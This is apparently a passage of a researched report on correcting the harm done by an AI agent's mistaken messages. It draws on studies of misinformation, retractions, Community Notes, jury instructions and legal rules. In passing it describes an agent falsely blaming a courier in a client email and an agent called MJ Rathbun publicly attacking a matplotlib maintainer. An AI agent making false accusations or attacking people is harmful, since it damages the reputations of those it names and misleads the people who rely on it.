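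The size of a claim's initial effect also matters. In one of the studies in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections undid the effect of false good news on people's attitudes but only partly undid the effect of false bad news. The corrections reduced both effects by about the same amount, but the bad news had changed attitudes more to begin with.

So if an agent wrongly tells a manager that a job applicant lied about a degree, a prompt and clear retraction will probably remove most of the harm. I would be less confident if the manager already distrusted the applicant. Even a little remaining doubt can decide the outcome when the manager is choosing between two similar applicants. The participants in these experiments also had no reason to doubt the retraction, whereas a manager may wonder whether somebody retracted the claim only because the applicant complained.

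### Can a correction make things worse?

For some years, many people thought that a correction could strengthen a false belief. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave people mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Correcting the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction seemed to strengthen conservatives' belief in it. This became known as the backfire effect. If it were common, a principal would have a good reason to keep quiet about an agent's mistakes.

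The backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it targets, turned out to be hard to reproduce. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired.

Other researchers worried that a correction might backfire by repeating the false claim and so making it more familiar. "Marsh Freight did not lose your order" repeats the words "Marsh Freight" and "lose" to Dana. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, note that earlier research had found little evidence for this. They thought the remaining danger was a correction reaching people who had never heard the claim, and they tested that too. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failure to reproduce backfire effects with myths about vaccines, which three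 ways of debunking had failed to correct in an earlier study.

Repeating the claim when correcting it may even help. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read short news stories. Some stories gave a cause, such as arson for a bushfire, and later replaced it with another, such as lightning. One version of the correction gave only the new cause, while another also reminded readers of the originally reported cause and said that the authorities had ruled it out.

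| Correction | Reliance on the false cause (0 to 1) | Readers who mentioned that the cause had changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – |
| New cause only | 0.55 | 32% |
| New cause and a reminder of the old one | 0.49 | 53% |

Readers also got through the correction slightly faster when it included the reminder, which suggests they found it easier to fit the two reports together. The reminder had only a small advantage, and because every reader in this experiment was given the false cause, we can't tell how much of the 0.49 was left over from that cause.

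This evidence clearly favours sending a correction. Usually, the worst likely outcome is that the correction achieves less than the principal hoped.

### What to write to Dana

Here is a correction that follows the research reasonably closely. It assumes that the principal, Sam Okafor, has checked what happened.

> **Subject:** Correction: Marsh Freight did not lose your order
>
> Dear Dana,
>
> This is Sam Okafor. At 10:15 this morning, my account sent you an email blaming Marsh Freight for losing your order. That was wrong. Marsh Freight never had it.
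>
> The order is late because we printed the wrong label, and it is still in our warehouse. I have just seen it there, and I attach a photo. It leaves tomorrow and should reach you on Thursday.
>
> If you have already complained to Marsh Freight, please tell me and I will write to them today to explain.
>
> Sam

The sentence about the label is probably the most important. It gives Dana another reason for the delay, so taking Marsh Freight out of the story doesn't leave the delay unexplained. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vaccination against misinformation* that a credible alternative explanation is often impossible to find outside the laboratory. A journalist correcting an early report about a fire may not know what caused it, but Sam can go to the warehouse to check what caused the delay.

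The email also names the false claim and says it is wrong. Sending only the new delivery date, or only the news about the label, would leave Dana to work out whether the earlier claim was still true. Wong and colleagues found that better readers benefited more from corrections, which is a reason to keep the wording simple for weaker readers.

The photo and the account of what happened add detail, and debunking works best with a detailed reason why the claim is false, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. Tone made little difference in the research it covers. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found that format also made little difference, so Sam needn't worry much about whether the true explanation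 or the false one comes first.

Sam's name comes at the top because readers seem to use what they know about a source mainly while reading. A source's sincerity may matter more than its expertise. Buczel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which corrections worked when the source was trustworthy, and its expertise made no difference. Sam is admitting a mistake that the first email blamed on somebody else, which should make the correction easier to believe.

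The draft doesn't explain that an AI agent wrote the first email, and there is little sign that doing so would help remove the false belief. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, gave 365 people the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Some read a plain correction, while others also learned that the false report had been an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. All the corrections helped, but the explanations had no detectable added effect. A second experiment, which also used a story about a van crash, gave the same result. Sam may have other reasons to mention the agent, such as honesty or the wish to repair Dana's trust, but the agent's role in the email doesn't explain why the order is late.

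One correction email should be enough. Buczel and colleagues report that repeating a correction helps when people have encountered the false claim several times, but not when they have encountered it only once. If the agent had blamed Marsh Freight in five weekly updates, Sam would have a better reason to repeat the correction.

### From news stories to email

Dana's situation differs from these experiments in several ways, most of which make a correction easier. Participants read about a fictional fire in a town they had never heard of and couldn't ask the investigator anything, but Dana can ring Sam. The order will also arrive on Thursday with a warehouse label on it, which is better evidence than participants get.

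The facts in ordinary business messages are also often simpler. With the £5,400 invoice, the right figure replaces the wrong one and leaves no gap, so the client is unlikely to keep believing that the bill is £5,400.

Walter and Murphy found that real misinformation is harder to correct than misinformation invented by researchers. The real misinformation in this research tends to be about politics, products or health, and people may have heard it many times and may care about it a great deal. An agent's mistaken email about a parcel is new to the reader and nobody's identity depends on it, so in this respect it is probably closer to the invented kind and may be easier to correct.

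The main difficulty is that whoever sends a correction may have a motive to lie. The investigator in the warehouse story has none, but Sam may well want to stay on good terms with Marsh Freight. Buczel and colleagues note that people tend to believe false information more than its correction, whatever the source of the correction. They also cite an argument that it can be rational to rely on the original claim if its source seems more reliable than the source of the correction. A client who reads "we can't deliver because we're short of money", followed an hour later by "please ignore that, our finances are fine", has some reason to believe the first message. Because the client's doubt in a case like that is reasonable and not a quirk of memory, better wording won't remove it, though an independent document might.

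The main reason to send a correction quickly is that Dana may act on the first email, for instance by cancelling the order. Speed may make less difference to whether she keeps the false belief. In the 1992 experiment, a correction on the very next page worked no better than one a few pages later, so a correction sent after five minutes may leave about as much of the false belief behind as one sent after half an hour. Walter and Tukachinsky found that delay makes corrections weaker, but this may apply mainly to longer gaps.

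How long a correction lasts is much less certain. The warehouse experiments tested people after about ten minutes, and Hey and colleagues waited 45 minutes. Dana's next choice of courier may be six months away. If the old version of the story stays in memory alongside the new one, as Hey and colleagues' results suggest, some of the suspicion could return as the correction fades. A principal who later hears Dana repeat the mistake should correct it again.

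False beliefs seem to be among the more repairable effects of an agent's message. A wrong price or date is usually compensable, and often close to reversible if the recipient hasn't acted on it. A false explanation or accusation is still usually worth correcting, but it would be unwise to let an agent assume that a second email will erase it. These conclusions assume that the recipient reads the correction, as every participant in these experiments had to do.

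### Corrections by AI, and warnings in advance

If the agent spots the error, it should probably tell Sam at once and let Sam sign the correction. The agent could send one faster itself, and according to the APA statement, corrections worked equally well whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or from another user. But that finding concerns health claims, and the algorithm wasn't correcting its own mistake. Dana would be hearing from a system that had just got the facts wrong, and a correction is weaker when its source has a poor record, as the blogger in the waterworks story did.

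A principal can also warn people before anything goes wrong. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who had learned in detail about continued influence before reading relied less on outdated information, but still relied on it somewhat. Buczel and colleagues taught participants beforehand to resist misleading claims, which helped when the correction came from a highly credible source.

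Few clients will read a lesson on memory before opening their email, so a short warning such as "An AI agent wrote this message and nobody has checked it" is more realistic. If the waterworks experiment is a good guide, the warning should go at the top, where Dana sees it before reading about Marsh Freight, rather than in small print under the signature. The drawback is that Dana would presumably also trust the agent's accurate messages less.

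## Whether a correction reaches everyone who relied on the original

Sam can send Dana a correction because Sam knows she received the original email. But suppose Dana had already forwarded that email to Tom, who books her company's couriers, and Tom had taken Marsh Freight off the approved list. Sam has never heard of Tom, so the correction goes only to Dana, and Marsh Freight stays off the list unless she passes the correction on.

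Nobody keeps track of where wrong emails end up, so the best evidence comes from scientific papers. A journal that finds a paper to be fraudulent or badly mistaken can publish a retraction, a notice that withdraws it. Later papers cite the work they use, so researchers can count how many authors kept using the withdrawn paper and how many mentioned the retraction.

### Citations after a retraction

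Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined whether articles citing 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, acknowledged the retractions. They collected the citing sentences from freely available articles. Of these sentences, 13,252 came from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, so most authors had time to hear about it before they submitted. Hsiao and Schneider searched for any acknowledgement, such as the word "retracted" within five sentences of the citation or a reference to the retraction notice, and checked the matches by hand. Only 722 of the 13,252 sentences, or 5.4%, came from articles that acknowledged the retraction.

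Many citations are passing mentions, so citing a retracted paper without acknowledging the retraction doesn't prove that the author relied on the bad result. Still, authors cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles before and after the retraction, which suggests that most used them as if they hadn't been retracted.

Publicity seems to help corrections reach people. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier studies in which 47.5% of citations to two retracted Covid-19 papers mentioned the retraction. For the notorious paper that linked the MMR vaccine to autism, the figure was about 72% in the years after its full retraction. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a related finding that highly cited papers lose more citations after a retraction. An agent's mistaken email about a courier will never get that kind of publicity, so the comparable figure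 for its correction is probably closer to the 5.4% than to the 72%.

### Notices that come too late

A retraction notice can't help people who have already finished with the paper, even if everybody sees it. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, matched 3,851 retracted papers with 19,255 similar unretracted ones. They counted mentions of each on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference works such as Wikipedia. The retracted papers got more attention than the others in the months after publication, but 93.6% of the retracted papers had no mentions in the month before their retraction. The retractions prompted some discussion of the retractions themselves, but mentions of the findings didn't fall any faster than before.

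Peng and colleagues counted posts, so they can't tell how many people read a retraction notice and changed their minds without posting about it. But the notices clearly came after most of the sharing was over.

Academic citations build up more slowly than posts, so a notice has a better chance of arriving in time, though it may still be late. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) reports on a study of 172 papers about clinical trials, all by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and attached a lesser warning to another 79. These notices appeared an average of five years after publication, around when citations of such papers usually peak, and had little or no detectable effect on later citations. The study's four authors think the result holds more widely, since the papers came from 65 journals, but Jodi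 Schneider, who co-wrote the PubMed study, is less convinced.

The consequences are easiest to see in medicine, where systematic reviews pool the results of many trials and doctors' guidelines rely on the reviews. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found 847 systematic reviews that had used at least one of 1,330 retracted trials in their calculations. Of these, 324 (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials, so the reviewers could have found the notice if they had checked. The other 523 came out before any of their trials had been retracted.

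Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of 8.4% of the pooled results and changed whether 16% were statistically significant. The 68 worst-affected reviews were used in 157 guideline documents. One of these reviews compared droperidol, a drug against sickness after surgery, with a placebo and found no difference in dizziness. All eight trials behind that finding have been retracted, so no evidence on the point remains. A 2014 guideline drew on the review when it called the safety of such drugs "well established".

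The people who wrote the 523 earlier reviews are in the same position as Tom. They made no mistake that careful reading could have prevented, and they would have to reopen finished work to apply a correction.

Sam can correct an email within the hour, while journals took a median of 21 months to retract the trials that Xu and colleagues studied. But people also act on emails sooner. If Tom edits his list ten minutes after Dana forwards the message, a correction sent after an hour will arrive too late to prevent the edit.

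### Taking the notice to the reader

Journals and databases mostly rely on labels to show readers who return to a paper that it has been retracted. In one check that Hsiao and Schneider describe, PubMed had labelled all 150 retracted papers that researchers looked up, but another database, CINAHL, had labelled none of them. A label also doesn't reach someone who saved a copy before the retraction and never goes back to the source.

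*[Correction to the paragraph above: "should see that it has been withdrawn" should read "should see a warning on it".]*

An alternative is to write to people who used the paper. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested this in a randomised trial of 15,921 retracted articles, reported in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*. For one group of articles, a program called RetractoBot emailed authors who had cited them about the retraction, delivering 246,749 emails in early 2024. It sent no emails for the other group.

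During the follow-up year, from May 2024 to May 2025, the two groups of articles gained new citations at practically the same rate. Yet of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions mentioned in the email.

The disappointing result may partly reflect who got the emails. RetractoBot emailed people who had already cited an article, but the trial counted new citations by anybody, including people who had never cited it and so got no email. DeVito and colleagues also suggest that reference management software, which increasingly warns users about retractions, may already be having an effect. The trial is good evidence that notifying people who have cited an article doesn't stop others from citing it, but weaker evidence about what the recipients did next.

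Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, found 88 reviews and guidelines that relied on 27 retracted trials in osteoporosis and neurology. They judged that 45 of the 88 would probably reach different findings without those trials. For 86 of the publications, they emailed either one or three authors, up to three times if nobody replied, and sometimes copied in the journal's editor. Writing to three authors got a reply in 62% of cases, compared with 40% for writing to one, but it didn't produce more corrections. A year after the emails, only nine of the publications had a correction.

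About half of these authors answered, and very few fixed anything, even where their findings probably depended on the bad trials. Correcting a published review takes far more work than putting a courier back on a list, which takes a minute. But the person who has to make the correction is often not the one who made the mistake, and may have little reason to hurry.

Corrections can also be flagged automatically. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes a bot that checks Wikipedia's references against a database of retractions and flags the matches, as well as browser extensions that warn readers when they meet a link to a retracted paper. Retracted papers make up only 0.034% of the 1.6 million papers that Wikipedia cites, or roughly 540, though one researcher interviewed said this mostly shows how rare retractions are. Such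 flags need a public list of withdrawn items and a stable way to identify each one, and nothing similar exists for email.

Sam therefore has to rely on Dana. The correction could include a line such as this:

> If you passed my email on to anyone, please forward this to them today, and tell me if somebody has already acted on it.

This may be enough if Dana forwarded the email once. It works less well if Tom has told two colleagues in person that Marsh Freight is unreliable, because they never saw the email and may not connect a correction with what Tom said. Scientific claims spread in the same way. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper, in which researchers examined 161 articles that had cited it only through other papers. Of these, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper, and a check of their reference lists would not have found it.

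### Notes under public posts

Nobody can list everyone who has read a public post. The best-studied way of correcting such posts is Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Corrections on X typically take hours to appear. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts and found that volunteers wrote the first note a median of 9.7 hours after the post. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which covers about 30,000 notes on health posts, the median was 10.4 hours, and notes then took a median of another 7.2 hours to get a verdict. *The trust consensus paradox*, by the disinformation research group ISD, reports a median of more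 than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, while most views come in the first few hours.

Most Community Notes on X never appear. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 8.9% of the notes that people wrote and 18.0% of those that AI accounts wrote. Most didn't get enough ratings for a verdict, though some of those may have been good. Verdicts took about as long for AI notes (a median of 6.0 hours) as for notes by people (6.3 hours), because humans rate both.

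Estimates conflict on how much a note helps once it is visible. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. It also cites evidence that notes make authors more likely to delete a post.

Even at the higher estimate, a note reduces total sharing by much less when a post spreads early. Suppose 1,000 people would share a post without a note, and 700 of them do so before the note appears. If the note then cuts sharing by 61%, it prevents 183 of the remaining 300 shares, or about 18% of the total. People who have already seen the post may never return to it and see the note.

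*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) acknowledges that notes can substantially slow the spread of individual posts, but finds no significant overall change in how much misleading content the corrected users later published. Correcting an agent's message likewise doesn't fix whatever led the agent to write it.

Unlike the volunteers on X, a principal whose agent posts something false controls the account, so they can edit or delete the post as soon as they notice the mistake, without waiting for anybody's rating. They may also notice it quickly if replies are open. On the 1,841 misleading posts, the first comment that corrected the post with a reason or evidence arrived after a median of 0.1 hours, or six minutes. A principal could reasonably instruct an agent that publishes posts to alert them when such a comment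 appears.

The principal has no control over copies, though, and a person attacked in a post may not even control the original. When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked the matplotlib maintainer, nobody knew who owned the agent, so there was no obvious person to ask for a correction.

### When the reader is software

Dana's company may have its own agent that reads her inbox. After Sam's first email, the agent saves the note "Marsh Freight loses orders." When the correction arrives, the agent has to find that note and change it.

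Software has an advantage over people in that a deleted note is gone, while a person who accepts a correction may still half-remember the original claim. But finding every copy is difficult, because the agent may have stored its note without recording which email it came from, or passed the claim to another program that ranks couriers. It may also have cancelled a booking with Marsh Freight within seconds, before Sam knew that anything was wrong.

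There is little direct evidence on how well agents update their memories after a corrected email, but several researchers have tested whether official corrections reach language models. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for known errors in public collections of text that developers use to train models. One collection of EU law contained the original, wrong text in 1,989 of the 2,082 cases that Gracia could test, or 95.5%. For example, the French version of one directive originally required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, which the EU later corrected to two years.

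*[Correction to the paragraph above: the source says only that the text concerned records "kept at least one year", so "required employers to keep certain records" should read "required certain records to be kept".]*

A collection of scientific papers contained about 12,200 retracted ones, and it had no notice of the retraction for 79% of them. Gracia also found 124 corrected mistakes in EU law that still appeared on web pages. Of these, 113 appeared only on sites outside the EU's own, which the EU can't edit.

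*[Correction to the paragraph above: the source says that the confirmed pages for 113 of the 124 were outside EU websites, and it did not look for every copy, so "turned up only outside" should read "turned up outside".]*

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on a correction, without giving them any documents. Most answers gave neither the original nor the corrected version. Of the 127 that did give one, 57 (45%) gave the wrong one. Gracia couldn't show that these mistakes came from the collections in the study. A single AI model also did nearly all the reading and judging, with very little human checking.

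A second test is more useful for anyone writing to Dana's agent. Gracia showed the models the original and corrected passages side by side and asked which one applied:

| What the models saw | Share of answers choosing the corrected text |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53% |
| The passages and the name of the law | 53% |
| The passages, each with its date and a label saying which was the correction | 93% |

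Without labels, the models did hardly better than chance, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever passage came second. With labels, those four chose the corrected text 99% to 100% of the time, but the smallest model did so only 65% of the time. The labels made the right answer almost obvious, which is a good reason to use them. A correction that software may read should give its date, identify the earlier message and state plainly that it replaces it. If Dana's agent stores only "Marsh Freight did not lose the order" beside its older note, with no dates, it may have no good way to choose between them.

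Labels help only if the model sees them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. The opposite mistake was rare, with 28 false claims of retraction in a comparison set of 34,070 sound articles. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives another example, in which a small model answered confidently from a finding that later work had overturned.

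*[Correction to the paragraph above: "that an article had not been retracted" should read "that the journal had not retracted an article", and "that later work had overturned" should read "without properly accounting for later revisions or retractions".]*

These studies used fairly weak models, and products that search the web should do better on papers whose retractions are public. But a private correction to Dana is not on the web, so her agent can find it only in her inbox or its own memory.

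### How much of the harm a correction repairs

A simple rule puts these obstacles together. Suppose that a false message does equal harm through each reader, and that a correction can't help a reader who has already acted. Then

share of harm repaired = share of readers reached × share who have not yet acted × share of belief removed

The second share counts only readers whom the correction reaches, and the third counts only those who also haven't acted yet.

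As an illustration with made-up numbers, say that 100 people read a false message. The correction reaches 70 of them. Of those 70, 80% have not yet acted, which leaves 56. For these 56, the correction removes 60% of the false belief, which is well within the wide range that experiments have found. Altogether:

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 0.34

About 66% of the harm remains, although none of the three inputs looks especially bad. That remaining share is what matters when a principal decides which messages an agent should ask about before sending.

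The rule also makes it easy to compare possible improvements. Each row below changes one input to its best possible value and leaves the other two alone:

| Improvement | Calculation | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.34 |
| Every reader has yet to act | 0.7 × 1 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| The correction reaches every reader | 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| The correction removes the whole false belief | 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.56 |

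With these numbers, a perfectly persuasive correction still leaves 44% of the harm. For a public post, the ranking of possible improvements could easily change. If a correction reaches only a fifth of the readers, making it perfectly persuasive raises the share of harm repaired from about 10% to 16%, while reaching every reader instead raises it to 48%.

An email to one known person is relatively easy to correct. If Sam notices the mistake within minutes, there might be a 95% chance that Dana reads the correction and a 95% chance that she hasn't acted by then, and the correction might remove 80% of the false belief. These numbers, which are also invented, multiply to about 0.72. This fits the view that a wrong email to a regular client is usually compensable. The same email is much harder to correct once Dana has forwarded it around her company.

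The rule is too pessimistic when actions can be undone. For example, Tom can restore Marsh Freight to the list, and a client who has overpaid can get a refund. But the rule is too optimistic if the readers who act fastest also do the most harm, because the correction is most likely to miss them.

The first input is also the hardest to estimate. Sam sent both the email and the correction only to Dana. If Dana forwarded the email to nine colleagues but didn't forward the correction, the correction reached one reader in ten. An agent that uses its own sent folder to calculate the share of readers reached would miss anyone the message was forwarded to, and would rate its messages as much easier to repair than they are.

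## Whether people can disregard true information they have been given

Suppose an agent negotiating an office lease for a small company offers the landlord £2,400 a month, then accidentally forwards an internal note giving the company's limit as £3,000. Because the note is accurate, the company has nothing to correct and can only ask the landlord to negotiate as if it had never arrived.

The landlord's information is true, unlike the false claims studied in research on the continued influence effect, and the landlord has good reason to use it. A landlord may therefore refuse to disregard the note, and even one who is willing to disregard it may be unable to.

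Courts regularly face a similar problem when a witness mentions something the jury should not have heard, such as an old conviction, and the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. Researchers have tested such instructions since the 1950s, mostly on mock jurors, who read or watch a fictional trial and then give a verdict.

### What happens when the judge gives a reason

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored. The judge's instruction to disregard the evidence didn't fully remove this effect, but the remaining effect was small.

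The legal scholar Sklansky (2013) quotes findings that, when evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions to disregard it worked better if the judge explained that it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant. They worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally.

The reasons that helped jurors disregard evidence mostly gave them grounds to think it was worth little. Jurors seem less willing to disregard illegally obtained evidence, which can be accurate. If the company with the lease tells its landlord "Our agent sent you this by mistake", that explains why the landlord shouldn't have the note but gives no reason to doubt the £3,000, so the landlord may be unwilling to disregard it too.

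Some individual experiments don't fit this pattern. Sklansky lists a 1999 experiment in which jurors did disregard illegally obtained evidence, and a 1995 one in which they disregarded a previous conviction only if nobody explained the legal reason for doing so. In the earliest study on the list, jurors told to ignore a driver's insurance awarded more damages, so asking people to disregard something can draw attention to it.

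### Setting a fact aside without forgetting it

Sklansky lists 33 studies and argues that they support instructions to disregard evidence more than lawyers and psychologists usually admit. A juror doesn't need to forget a fact to give it less weight. Some of the studies had no group that heard the evidence without the instruction, so they can't show whether the instruction helped. Sklansky likens this to testing a drug by comparing patients who took it with people who were never ill.

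An instruction to disregard evidence may be good enough for a court if it reduces the evidence's influence. Full reversal, the stricter test also used for corrections, requires instructed jurors to match jurors who never heard the evidence, and on average they didn't.

Deliberating together seems to help jurors disregard inadmissible evidence. In studies that recorded their discussions, when someone mentioned such evidence, other jurors reminded them to leave it out. One experiment that Sklansky describes found that instructions changed the verdicts of jurors who deliberated, but not their beliefs about the case. Similarly, the most a principal can probably hope for after a disclosure is that the recipient still knows the information but acts as they would have without it. However, the landlord has no fellow jurors to remind them to disregard the £3,000.

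Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tried to improve on the plain instruction by adding four things:

- The defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for raising the evidence.
- The judge explained why the evidence was less relevant.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard anything inadmissible.
- Jurors gave advice to help future jurors do the same.

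In the second experiment, 624 people gave a verdict on a shooting in a bar fight. Three of the four groups learned that the defendant had an old conviction. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the plain instruction as with the full package. But this difference was significant only on a test for an effect in the predicted direction, and a comparison of all four groups found no significant difference.

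Hearing about the old conviction also made no detectable difference, so the instructions may have had little effect to remove. The group that got the package had the lowest conviction rate, below even the group that never heard about the old conviction, so the package may simply have made people more sympathetic to the defendant. It has not been shown to make people ignore an email.

### What judges could and couldn't ignore

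Judges ought to be better than jurors at disregarding information, since they know the rules and the reasons for them. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested 265 American judges at five conferences in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* Each judge read and decided several short cases. Some judges got a version containing information that the law required them to ignore, while others got the same case without it.

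The table leaves out judges who ruled that they were allowed to use the information.

| What the judges had to ignore | What they decided | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demand for $175,000 in failed settlement talks | Average damages for a lost arm | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A demand for $10 million in failed settlement talks | Average damages for a lost arm | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
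| A plaintiff's private conversation with a lawyer | Rulings for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| An alleged sexual assault victim's sexual history | Convictions | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| An injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a defendant gave prosecutors, who had promised not to use them | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun that police found in a car | Rulings that police had grounds to search it | 23.9% | 27.7% |
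| A confession obtained after police refused to call a lawyer | Convictions | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The judges seem to have ignored the results of the car search and the confession. All the other information influenced them, though the effect of the fraud convictions fell just short of statistical significance.

The settlement demands most closely resemble the landlord's note. The judges had tried to help the parties settle before the trial and heard how much the plaintiff would accept. The case materials reminded them that they couldn't consider this when setting damages. A few very large awards skew the averages, but the medians moved in the same directions as the averages, from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one.

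The private conversation is a good test of whether people can follow their own rulings. The plaintiff claimed that a film studio had promised a producer credit, but admitted to a lawyer, on tape, that the subject had never come up. Two-thirds of the judges who heard about the tape ruled that it was privileged, meaning that the studio had no right to it and the judge couldn't use it. These judges then found for the plaintiff 29.2% of the time, about half as often as judges who knew nothing of the tape. The other third admitted the tape as evidence and found for the plaintiff at nearly the same rate, 25%. Only 12 judges admitted it, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that excluding the tape did much to reduce its influence.

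It isn't clear why the confession and the search were different. Both involve constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges take constitutional rules more seriously than the rule protecting a client's conversations with a lawyer. They suggest that judges may be more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision, as with a criminal conviction or a ruling on a search, but they would need more data to test this. If so, this matters for agents' messages, because nobody reviews a landlord's decision about the rent.

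The judges may also have been slightly influenced in those two cases. The search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 21% chance of detecting one of 10 points.

### The curse of knowledge

Perhaps the judges could have ignored the information but chose not to because they wanted a fair result. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that this explains the effect of the settlement demands, since it is hard to see why fairness would require a smaller award after a small demand. Still, a cleaner test would penalize people for using what they know.

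*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) describes an experiment that tested whether traders could disregard true information. First, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's 1980 earnings. A second group of students got the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included, then traded assets that each paid the first group's average prediction for a company. The true earnings therefore didn't affect what an asset was worth, and a trader who let them influence the price would tend to pay too much or sell for too little.

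If better-informed people could ignore what they knew, their estimates of the first group's prediction would not have leaned towards the true figure. Camerer and colleagues measured how far they did lean with a simple model:

estimate = w × true figure + (1 − w) × uninformed prediction

A w of 0 means the trader ignored the true figure completely, and a w of 1 means the trader assumed that everybody knew it. As a made-up example, suppose the first group predicted earnings of $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00. A trader who estimates that the group predicted $3.40 has a w of 0.4, because 0.4 × 4.00 + 0.6 × 3.00 = 3.40.

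Prices generally settled between the uninformed prediction and the true figure. Another 32 students made the same estimates without trading and earned a dollar each time they came within 10% of the uninformed prediction. They were biased too, and telling some of them the right answer after each attempt didn't reduce the bias. Trading reduced it by about half. Camerer and colleagues call this bias the curse of knowledge.

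A landlord who wants to ignore the note has to work out what rent they would have held out for if they didn't know about the £3,000, and their guess will probably lean towards that figure. This is similar to what the traders had to do, though not quite the same, because the traders were estimating what other people believed rather than making a decision without a fact. The landlord also has less reason to try than the traders did, because using the information can earn the landlord up to £600 a month, whereas it lost the traders money.

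### Replacing the person who knows

Courts can restore a jury's ignorance only by starting again with different people. A judge who thinks no instruction can repair the damage can declare a mistrial, and a new jury hears the case without the forbidden evidence. According to Sklansky, the US Supreme Court won't rely on instructions for involuntary confessions, or for certain powerfully incriminating statements by a co-defendant who doesn't testify.

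Most rules of evidence work by keeping evidence from the jury, so a judge has to tell jurors to disregard something only when that fails. An approval gate can likewise stop an agent's message before it reaches the recipient.

Wistrich and colleagues similarly recommend that one judge handle the settlement talks and another decide the case. Some of the judges in their study, faced with the privileged tape, also wrote on the questionnaire that they would step aside, and one drew an extra box marked "recuse self" and ticked it.

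A principal can sometimes copy this. If an agent sends a manager an employee's medical diagnosis just before a promotion decision, the company can give the decision to another manager who hasn't seen it. This works only if the first manager doesn't pass on the diagnosis, and it doesn't undo the employee's embarrassment. The company looking for an office can't replace the landlord, though it could rent from somebody else.

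### Privileged documents sent by mistake

American law has a detailed procedure for when one side in a lawsuit accidentally gives the other its confidential communications with its own lawyers. This sometimes happens because the two sides often have to give each other large numbers of documents. Confidential communications with lawyers are normally privileged, so the other side has no right to see them.

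Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the sender can notify the other side that a document is privileged and explain why. The recipient must then:

1. promptly return, destroy or set aside the document and any copies;
2. not use or disclose what is in it until the claim is settled;
3. take reasonable steps to get it back from anyone they have already given it to.

A recipient who disagrees can give the document to the judge under seal and ask for a ruling.

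A careless sender can still lose the privilege. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the privilege generally survives an accidental disclosure in a federal case if the sender took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and promptly took reasonable steps to fix it. A law firm that let an agent send documents without anyone checking them might have trouble meeting the first condition. The judge can also order in advance that neither side will lose its privilege through disclosures connected with the case.

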